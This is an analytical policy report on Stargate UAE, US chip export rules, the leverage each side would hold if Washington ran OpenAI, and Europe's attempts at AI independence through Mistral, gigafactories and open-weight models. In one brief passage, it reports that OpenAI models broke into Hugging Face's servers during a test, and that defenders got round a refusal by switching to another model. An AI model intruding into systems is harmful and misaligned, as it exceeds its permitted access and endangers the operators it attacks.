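President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. It was to cover ten square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full size could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand. Stargate UAE accounts for 1 of the 5 gigawatts.

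G42, an Emirati AI company, is the builder and landlord. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls it, so a tenant that had a dispute with G42 would soon be dealing with the Emirati state.

It is less certain who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but says Oracle may also be able to buy chips for the site under the reported export agreements. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

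The two governments reserved the campus's compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. These companies could serve customers within about 3,200 kilometres of Abu Dhabi, an area with nearly half the world's population. The UAE expects to be a heavy user itself. OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide and has since signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

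| Layer | Who controls it | What Washington could order directly |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power | G42 and the UAE government | Nothing |
| Chips | Probably G42 | An end to new deliveries |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Withdrawal of staff and software |
| Models | OpenAI | Removal of the weights |

### How much is running

As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI listed no working capacity at Stargate UAE. It expected the first two buildings to open in December and the whole cluster by early 2028.

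| Date | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 0 MW | 0 | $0 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 200 MW | 253,000 | $7.6 billion |
| January 2028 (projected) | 1,000 MW | about 2.02 million | $37.9 billion |

Between the two projected dates, power would grow fivefold and computing eightfold, presumably because later chips do more work per watt.

The evidence for these projections is thin. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows the two buildings partly built and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI estimated the December date by comparing them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late. The 2028 date assumes that G42 builds eight more buildings of 100 megawatts each.

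The first two buildings were complete on 8 December, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the main construction stages at two AI sites (Al-Ittihad, *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي*, 2026). But engineers can take months to install and test the machines in a finished building, and there is no public evidence yet that OpenAI is running models in either one.

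The full cluster would equal about 12 percent of the world capacity that Stanford HAI reported in 2026. But if world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the cluster's share would be only 1 or 2 percent by January 2028. That would still be a very large amount of compute for a country of the UAE's size, though the United States could manage without it.

### How the chips became licence-free

Biden-era rules required exporters to get US government approval for every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE. In January 2025 the outgoing administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which also controlled some model weights. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy unlimited chips, countries of concern could buy none, and the rest, including the UAE, faced a cap.

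The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the campus ceremony. Under a preliminary agreement that followed, up to 500,000 advanced chips a year could go to the UAE, a fifth of them to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

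The older licence requirements still applied, and officials approved sales slowly. On 19 November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not publish. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute urged it to publish them, because chipmakers and data-centre operators needed to know the rules before they invested.

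The approval was small for a project of this size. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips, so the 35,000 approved would fill 70 megawatts. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts the figure at 100 megawatts. On either estimate, the approved chips would fill at most half of G42's first two buildings. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

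That month BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category for long-standing US allies in Europe and Asia. Just Security says this gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access". Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* is more cautious, because BIS widened the licence exceptions but did not abolish licensing.

For AI chips the cautious reading is clearly right. As Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains, only approved organisations can receive them without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the list:

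- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud-computing company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Anthropic is not on the list. Listed organisations face no annual limit on chips. At 100,000 chips a year, G42 alone would have needed about five years to fill a gigawatt of capacity.

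The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives Washington's reasons for the change: the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its help in the American war against Iran and its commitment to stop others from diverting or misusing American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its investment at home with investment in American data centres. Soliman adds a competitive reason, that Gulf sites let American companies serve Asia and Africa before Chinese suppliers do.

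BIS kept several ways to stop the chip deliveries. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The approval also does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which contains one of the sections Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. BIS could therefore probably send Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for deliveries to Abu Dhabi if it could cite a suitable security risk. It could also change the rule quickly, because export rules of this kind need no public consultation. The July rule took effect on the day BIS announced it.

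### An American G42?

Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must apply for new approval if they have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In September, G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Another option was to set up a new US company. G42 declined to discuss the talks, and nobody had made a final decision.

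G42 had already made substantial concessions to get its chips. In 2024 it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its clusters. In April, however, the department said G42 and its American partners were still exploring the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

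TNW argues that American ownership would turn G42's temporary permission into something like a property right. This seems too hopeful, because Amazon and OpenAI are wholly American and still appear on a list that BIS can change.

American ownership would also weaken the UAE's position in a takeover of OpenAI. At present, Washington can refuse to sell G42 more chips but has little direct authority over those G42 already owns. If G42 became an American company, US officials could probably give it orders about its chips, as they can with Microsoft's chips in a Danish data centre, though the UAE would keep the land and the power supply.

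American shareholders would offer some protection against Washington shutting the site, because they would lose money and could lobby or sue, as American companies did in June.

### China and the Trump family's business

Critics of the chip sales fear that China will use Emirati data centres to get around American export controls. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report, cites press reports that G42 supplied technology China used to improve its missiles, and that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm after promising to sell them. Just Security objects that limits on Chinese companies' remote use of the UAE's data centres lapse where exporters no longer need a licence, because the US government had imposed those limits through conditions in the export licences.

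Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the July rule "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The monitoring system would answer part of the objection if American officials could see who was renting the machines and why. Nobody outside the two governments can yet judge whether it works.

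The other objection concerns the sale of a stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the business. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. The Senate Democrats list ten later decisions by the administration that helped the UAE, including the chip approvals, and suggest that the payment may have bought them.

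The timing is a good reason to investigate but does not prove a trade. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Helberg rejected the suggestion, arguing that the administration wants to sell American chips abroad anyway. Humain received approval for as many chips as G42, which gives his argument some support.

The danger for the UAE is that another administration may regard the whole arrangement as tainted. Just Security expected closer scrutiny if Congress changed hands in November 2026. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, three months before G42's approval expires.

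### The Iranian strikes

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, added the risk of physical attack, which export licences cannot prevent. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

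Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name in April, in a video with a map of the supposed site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was also a target.

By September, Emirati officials were redesigning the campus, according to Reuters. They expected to spread most of the 5 gigawatts across several places and were considering underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north. The plans also included interceptors against drones and missiles. The first phase would continue at the original site with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. State-backed companies had kept building through the war after taking steps to protect their workers, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

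The war threatens the Gulf's main commercial advantage, speed. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to a model by two of the Just Security article's writers. Their wartime scenario adds a six-month delay, 10 percent to construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital cost a year. Under those assumptions, building in the UAE takes longer than in the United States and earns lower returns. Insurance for the finished Stargate cluster would cost about $190 million a year.

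These assumptions could prove too pessimistic if the fighting ends, or too optimistic if a missile hits the site. Either way, a US government that owned OpenAI would have a strong security reason to keep the company's best model weights out of Abu Dhabi. Officials who withdrew them might be worried about Iran rather than trying to punish the UAE.

### If Washington ran OpenAI

No country has been through this, so the following steps are inferences from who owns each layer and which rules apply now. The lease and operating contracts are not public, and their terms could change some of these inferences.

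| Possible step | What the UAE would still have | Who would hold more leverage |
|---|---|---|
| The state-run OpenAI stays | A tenant and access to its models | Neither side clearly |
| OpenAI leaves with its weights | Buildings, power and probably the chips | Washington |
| New chips stop | The installed chips | Washington, increasingly |
| Support and spare parts end | A slowly shrinking cluster | Washington, increasingly |
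| The UAE takes over the site | Everything physical | The UAE for a few days, then Washington |

OpenAI would most likely stay in the UAE at first. Its new managers would inherit customers who needed computing power, and constructing a US replacement for even one 100-megawatt building takes about two years. That delay gives the UAE some bargaining power over rent, electricity and its own share of the capacity. The UAE also controls permits and visas for the engineers.

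The US managers could still keep military and intelligence work in the United States, use Abu Dhabi for ordinary customers, and cut the capacity for Emirati ministries whenever American demand rose. The UAE might also have doubts, since a data centre run by the US government beside an American air base would be an even more tempting target for Iran.

If OpenAI left, its staff could erase the model weights within a day and disable their administrator accounts. G42 would then be in the same position as the Gulf investor. Core42 already runs American chips under security controls elsewhere in the UAE, so it could probably restart the machines with open-weight models in weeks or months. Emirati ministries that had built services on OpenAI's models would have to test and adapt replacements.

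If G42 owned everything in the first two buildings and wrote off their $7.6 billion cost over five years, it would lose about $4 million for each day they stood empty. The true figure would be lower, because buildings last longer than chips, but G42 would still want another tenant quickly. The Star's *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025) reported that G42 was negotiating with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Those companies might welcome the space if Washington had taken over only OpenAI, but if it controlled several labs, officials could tell the others not to come. A tenant not on the approved list might also be a problem, because the July rule covers transfers of chips within the UAE as well as exports to it.

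After 6 April 2027, Washington could stop new chips without sending a letter, by letting G42's approval lapse and refusing any later application. The harm would depend on how much G42 had already installed. A halt after the first phase would leave the UAE with 253,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of what Epoch AI projects for early 2028, but if the whole cluster had already opened, a halt would do little damage for the first year.

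G42 has tried to reduce its dependence on Nvidia by seeking chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. This protects it against a shortage at Nvidia, but all four companies are American, so Washington could stop all of them from supplying G42 at the same time. Chinese chips would avoid that problem, but using them would break the deal that gave the UAE its American chips.

Just Security argues that the administration has given away control over compute, one of America's most valuable assets. This is largely right for chips already delivered, since Washington cannot switch them off by changing an export rule. But Washington has kept control over the next generation of chips, which is probably more valuable because chips age so fast.

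Losing support would cause damage more slowly. Nvidia's existing software would keep working but get no more security fixes, and G42 could replace broken parts only from its own stock. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year (an illustrative figure), 86 percent would still work after three years. Losing specialists might cause damage sooner. By one estimate, only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, so the country relies heavily on foreigners, including Americans whom the US government could bar from helping.

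As a last resort, the UAE could take over the site. Its police could close the gates and its power company could cut the electricity within an hour, which would interrupt OpenAI's service across the region. But seizing the machines would not give the UAE a usable model if OpenAI had encrypted the weights and kept the keys elsewhere. If the encryption failed, the UAE would have a copy of a frontier model, and Washington would treat that far more seriously than the loss of a building.

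Washington could respond to a seizure outside AI. American forces help defend the UAE against Iran. Emirati investments in the United States are worth more than $1 trillion, by the US government's count, and the president could try to freeze many of them. They include part of Aligned, an American data-centre company that a group including the Abu Dhabi investor MGX bought at a $40 billion valuation, according to Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*. The UAE would therefore probably seize the site only if it had already lost most of what a seizure would put at risk.

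Emirati money gives Abu Dhabi more influence before a takeover than it would afterwards. In November, funds in the region were reportedly discussing investing in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. A private company that needs the money has reason to keep these investors happy, but a lab backed by the US Treasury would need them much less. The US government might still want their capital for data centres in the United States.

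### A site in Norway or Britain

OpenAI also announced Stargate projects in Norway and Britain in 2025. A site in either country would be well away from the Iranian missiles, and buyers there do not need to be on a list like the UAE's. Both countries are also closer military allies of the United States than the UAE is, although that did not protect Britain's AI testers in September 2026.

The legal gap between the UAE and allies such as Norway and Britain is smaller than it looks. On paper, BIS requires a licence for the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but it has announced that it enforces this only for certain countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other restricted places. The UAE is the exception in group A:5 because BIS still enforces the requirement there for buyers outside the approved list. Officials could start enforcing it for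 Norway or Britain by changing their guidance.

The layers would otherwise work much as they do in Abu Dhabi, and the outcome would again depend largely on whether a local or an American company owned the chips. A seizure would be harder for Norway or Britain than for the UAE, because the owners could fight it in independent courts. Those courts would also make both countries safer for an American tenant, which might be one reason for Washington to leave its machines there.

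### The UAE's own hedges

The UAE has been preparing alternatives to American models since before the July rule. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, has published open-weight models called Falcon since 2023. G42 could run them after an American withdrawal. The Falcon models have not matched the best American ones, so they are better suited to keeping services running than to competing at the frontier.

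G42 is also relying on open models built by others. It owns hundreds of thousands of chips but no frontier model, so it needs someone else to publish one. In July 2026 it joined an alliance that Nvidia had started to support open models, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026). In October, according to Gulf Daily News' *UAE Business* (2026), it signed memoranda with AMI Labs, the company of the French AI researcher Yann LeCun, though such memoranda usually commit neither side to much.

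MGX has invested in a data-centre campus near Paris, where the French developer Mistral is the main customer. Just Security takes this as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside both the American and the Chinese systems. The investment would give the UAE a share in compute that Iranian missiles could not easily hit and a US order to OpenAI could not easily cut off. The UAE would still not control that compute, because the French government could put French users first in a shortage.

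## Europe's attempt to build its own models and compute

The data-centre campus near Paris in which MGX invested is part of a wider European effort to depend less on American AI. By late 2026 Europe had one developer, Mistral, whose open-weight model wrote code about as well as the best Chinese ones. Europe also planned large public data centres but had secured little of the money for them, and it still bought nearly all its advanced AI chips from American companies. These efforts could not replace OpenAI or Anthropic if Washington took them over, but they might achieve the smaller and much cheaper aim of keeping a Danish hospital's letters going out.

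### The reaction in June

Many European politicians concluded from the June cut-off that Europe should not depend on AI that others can switch off. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe called AI infrastructure as essential as electricity and warned that whoever controls it can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Aura Salla thought Europe was better off without the two models, but she still objected to building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that Europe should join the race. She argued that if European models are only a few percentage points worse, closing the gap may not justify the cost, and that smaller models can run in smaller data centres.

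The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, published a fuller response, *Dependence Day?* (2026), on 15 June. It treats the shutdown as the latest of several cut-offs. In 2019, for example, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. The Council thought a long or widespread loss of ordinary software, such as office programs, was unlikely. It worried more that AI would stop being a cheap commodity and become a scarce resource that a few governments and companies ration.

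Many of the Council's proposals concern demand. It wants public bodies to favour European suppliers, large industrial firms to buy more from them, and the EU to make switching between suppliers easier. It would also reserve part of Europe's public supercomputers, such as Jupiter in Germany, for research on frontier models. It sees a chance to recruit foreign engineers whom the June order barred from their own employers' models, though it admits that few French employers besides Mistral and AMI Labs could offer them frontier work.

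Isabelle Szczepanski wrote in *Fable 5* (2026) that Europe had plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacked results.

### What the EU proposed and what it funded

The European Commission had presented its main plan on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plan included two draft laws, Chips Act 2.0 for semiconductors and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which had already been delayed several times. Draft EU laws are not binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which often takes more than a year.

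The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which requires growth of 17 to 25 percent a year. World AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Europe could therefore meet its target and still see its share of world capacity fall, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because some of the world's growth comes from better chips rather than more data centres.

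The whole package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years. In June the Commission had not decided who would pay. Critics thought the draft rules on public purchasing were too weak. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure.

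On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). The Commission accepted that Europe needs its own frontier models, which would cost "hundreds of billions of euro", and that public budgets could cover only part of this. It also promised a blueprint for access to advanced AI, with contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. Sevenard and Cook take this promise as proof that Brussels now expects another cut-off. The blueprint is also the cheapest item in the plan, and perhaps the one that would help a hospital soonest.

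Europe's most concrete step came on 30 July, when the EU invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports a public investment of €10 billion. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, that sum includes matching funds from member states, and the EU hopes private investors will add €20 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the money actually committed at about €1 billion.

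In June, AI Frontiers criticised the EU for scaling down its gigafactory plans. The July call raised the number of sites, but each would be modest. The full €30 billion (about $34 billion) is less than the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI projects Stargate UAE alone will cost. At the same cost per watt, each of the seven European sites would have about 130 megawatts for computing, compared with 1,000 megawatts at Stargate UAE.

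The American company Meta alone spends far more. According to AI Frontiers, it planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget. By October, Fortune was reporting up to $145 billion. The table uses $125 billion and an exchange rate of $1.14 to the euro.

| European sum | What it is for | How long Meta takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | Gigafactories, committed by July 2026 | 3 days |
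| €3 billion | Mistral's latest funding round | 10 days |
| €10 billion | Gigafactories, planned public money | 33 days |
| €30 billion | Gigafactories, with the hoped-for private money | 100 days |
| €422 billion | The whole package, over ten years | Almost 4 years |

Money does not guarantee a frontier model either. In June, AI Frontiers judged that Meta's models still fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's despite this spending.

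### Mistral

Mistral has come closest to the frontier of any European developer. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in Paris in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest equity round by a European technology company. The Korean company Samsung led the round, and the co-leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. The Dutch company ASML led the previous round. Nvidia and several American funds also own shares.

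Mistral's funding round is small by American standards. Anthropic agreed in May to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity, and the whole round would cover less than three months of that.

Mistral's newest model, Large 4, has 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Mistral trained it in its own European data centres on 3,800 Nvidia chips, about a ninth of the number the US government approved for G42 in November 2025. The cluster draws 10 megawatts. Mistral expected to have 50 megawatts of its own by the summer of 2026, a quarter of what Epoch AI projects for the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi.

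The results are impressive for so little hardware. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well AI agents do programming work. The scores come from Mistral and from Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

| Model | Developer | Weights published? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, United States | No | 60.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Yes | 41% |
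| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Yes | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Yes | 21% |

Mistral also paid for blind comparisons, in which graders judged programming answers without knowing which model had written them. The graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese open-weight models, but chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over it 78 percent of the time. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that on wider tests the firm Artificial Analysis placed the October preview behind open models from four Chinese developers, although it was the best model from outside the United States and China. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called the finished version the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but two Chinese open models score 5 and 6 points higher on the company's own chart of a leading cybersecurity index.

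An American security official might see Large 4 as a problem because it can reproduce real software flaws, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. Mistral found that the model refused about 97 percent of malicious requests, but anyone who has its weights can retrain it to refuse fewer. Before publishing the weights on 29 October, Mistral let security firms and government agencies test a less restricted version, much as Anthropic had done through Glasswing. Anthropic could still withdraw its model after testing, but Mistral could not recall the weights once they were published.

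Europe's second option is weaker. The German developer Aleph Alpha has merged with Canada's Cohere, which AI Frontiers welcomes as an example of middle powers investing in one another. Leicht groups Cohere with Mistral as developers that efficiently copy what works at the frontier but remain some distance behind it. The merger may produce one stronger supplier outside direct American control, but Germany now shares that supplier with Canada, and the supplier's customers would still need American chips.

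### American chips and American clouds

No European company makes a substitute for Nvidia's chips. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, said in June (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). He thought it was too early for Mistral to design its own chips. The gigafactories will also use American chips. An American embargo would therefore leave Europe, like the UAE, with only the chips it had already installed.

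The EU also relies on companies from outside the bloc, most of them American, for more than 70 percent of its cloud computing, so even users of a European model can depend on an American company. If the Danish hospital ran Mistral Large 4 through Microsoft's cloud, an order to Microsoft could still cut off its access. Mistral offers to host the model itself, under European law and without relying on other cloud companies. That would protect the hospital only while Mistral had enough chips to serve everyone who needed its hosting in an emergency.

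AI Frontiers proposes using Europe's data centres as a bargaining tool. American developers are short of computing power, so if Europe hosted a large part of their work, it could make restrictions damaging to them. The French Council agrees that hosting might help in negotiations. It adds that data centres in France would not stop the US government from cutting off the American services running in them, and that Europe gains little independence if American companies take most of the capacity.

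The two positions conflict less if Europeans own the chips. An American company renting them would have something to lose in a dispute, and if it left, the owner could run an open-weight model on them. The worst arrangement for Europe would be American-owned chips that serve mostly American customers, and the market could easily produce that without rules on ownership.

### The International Criminal Court and its Microsoft accounts

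US sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague show how an American decision can affect a European institution through ordinary office software. President Trump authorised the sanctions in February 2025, objecting to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, whose countries are not members. His order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

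Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed the wider story, saying that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost access to its services, and said it had been in touch with the court throughout. The two accounts can both be right, since Khan lost his email but the court as a whole kept its contract. The public still does not know exactly who decided to disconnect him or whether the sanctions strictly required it.

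Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, also came under US sanctions later in 2025 and no longer has access to American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

These sanctions applied to named people, so they are weak evidence that Washington would disconnect a whole hospital. They are stronger evidence of how a cut-off works. The officials worked in the Netherlands for an international body, but this did not protect them because their supplier was American and had to obey American law. In 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services, but a state-run lab could hardly make the same promise.

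### Open-weight models as the fallback

Europe's most practical protection is a model it can download. According to Nolan, Stock said that customers in banking, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity" because they fear losing access to closed models.

Open models also do some work that closed ones refuse. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's security team asked Anthropic's models for help, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. The team finished it with an open model from Z.ai.

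The best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 | 93 |
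| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 | 177 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models typically trail the frontier by about four months. A single figure can be misleading, because the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

These measurements may make the fallback look safer than it is. They cover only models on public sale, and a government-run lab could keep its best models secret. The gap might also widen if Washington closed American models to foreigners after a takeover. The French Council believes that Chinese developers almost certainly caught up partly by distilling those models. Without access to them, later open models might improve more slowly.

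The best open models are mostly Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture, includes a timeline of important releases with four entries for February to August 2026, all from Chinese companies. Stock, who sells the main European alternative, warned that such models could face export controls and that someone could alter one to leak a customer's secrets. A ministry can reduce the risk of leaks by running the model on machines with no internet connection. Export controls are harder to avoid, because Beijing could keep its best models at home, as Washington did in June.

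Developers also have a commercial reason not to release their models openly. Leicht points out that a developer struggles to meet its revenue targets while giving away its strongest models, and that nobody has solved the problem of misuse. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Running a large open model also takes a lot of hardware. If each of Large 4's trillion parameters takes up one byte, the weights fill about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 13 chips for the weights, plus memory for users' text. Storing the weights less precisely could halve the space they take up, usually with some loss of quality. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes it faster and cheaper to run, but the rest must still be in memory.

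A Danish hospital could hardly justify buying that on its own. Denmark's regional health authorities could share a cluster, or the hospital could use a smaller open model that fits on one or two chips and writes adequate letters. Either way, it would need people who can install the model, secure it and check its medical language before anyone relies on it. An organisation that started only after access was cut off would probably need months, and would be competing for chips with other hospitals across Europe.

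### ASML's machines

Every leading AI developer depends on a European company, ASML, which is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's processors. An article in AI Frontiers argues that the United States cannot restrict access to its models indefinitely while it depends on allies for such equipment, and that Europe should coordinate with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control other parts of the supply chain.

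Threatening to withhold ASML's machines would be awkward for Europe. The Dutch government, not the EU, licenses ASML's exports, so the Netherlands would carry most of the risk on behalf of the other 26 member states. The machines also contain American technology, including a light source made in California, and the US government could stop those parts from reaching ASML. It has already used this kind of influence to persuade the Dutch government to keep the most advanced machines out of China.

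A ban would also mostly hurt companies it isn't aimed at, because ASML's biggest customers include TSMC and Samsung. Samsung has just become one of Mistral's largest backers, and fewer chips from TSMC would mean fewer for Europe's own gigafactories. The line "obvious retaliation is self-defeating", which Sevenard and Cook quote from the Europe 2031 scenario, applies here.

Pressure through ASML would also take effect slowly. Chipmakers would keep producing chips with the machines they already own, so withholding new ones might not reduce supply for a year or more. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would hurt sooner, perhaps within months, but a US order can switch off a model in an evening. ASML therefore gives Europe leverage in a long negotiation but little help in the first weeks of a cut-off.

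### Is a national champion worth the money?

Leicht thinks most middle powers should not try to build frontier models, and that half-succeeding may be worse than failing. Leicht writes that the strategy of building them "fails extraordinarily slowly". A government that has put a few hundred million euros into a national champion will keep hearing that the project is going well. Admitting a mistake would be embarrassing, so the government waits another year, and by the time the project has plainly failed, it is too late to negotiate good import deals.

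The government may also force people to use the champion's products by taxing foreign rivals, regulating them more heavily or reserving public contracts for the champion. Leicht says, for example, that French civil servants begin meetings by struggling with a home-grown video-call program before giving up and using the telephone. With AI, he argues, whole industries could fall behind competitors with better tools.

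The evidence so far supports only part of this. Most of the named investors in Mistral's latest round were private, so taxpayers would bear only part of a loss. The Commission's draft would do little to tie buyers to European suppliers, since 90 percent of cloud contracts would remain open to all. The danger lies more in future rules, because the French Council and Caffarra both want stronger ones favouring European suppliers, and Mistral would have good reason to support these.

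Leicht's doubts about the economics are harder to answer. If following the frontier costs more as the frontier advances, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders, a follower needs more money each year to stay the same distance behind. Mistral has kept its costs low by training on very little hardware, but nobody knows whether that can continue. Its customers could also download a Chinese model of similar quality for free.

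Kevin Frazier objected to national AI programmes on other grounds. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025), he distinguished strong sovereignty, in which a country controls its own data, chips, talent and energy, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies supply some of these. He feared that the strong form would put military uses ahead of medicine and education and encourage an arms race. Europe is far from strong sovereignty. But the weak form works only while the allies remain trustworthy, and Frazier wrote 14 months before the June order.

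The case for building is strongest when the aim is modest. Sevenard and Cook would consider the effort a success if European industry, defence and research could keep running after losing access to American models. Even Leicht concedes that European allies might keep Mistral going as a joint fallback. Mistral could serve that purpose without matching Anthropic, as long as it kept publishing decent models if Chinese labs stopped, and Europe owned enough chips to run them for hospitals, power companies and ministries.

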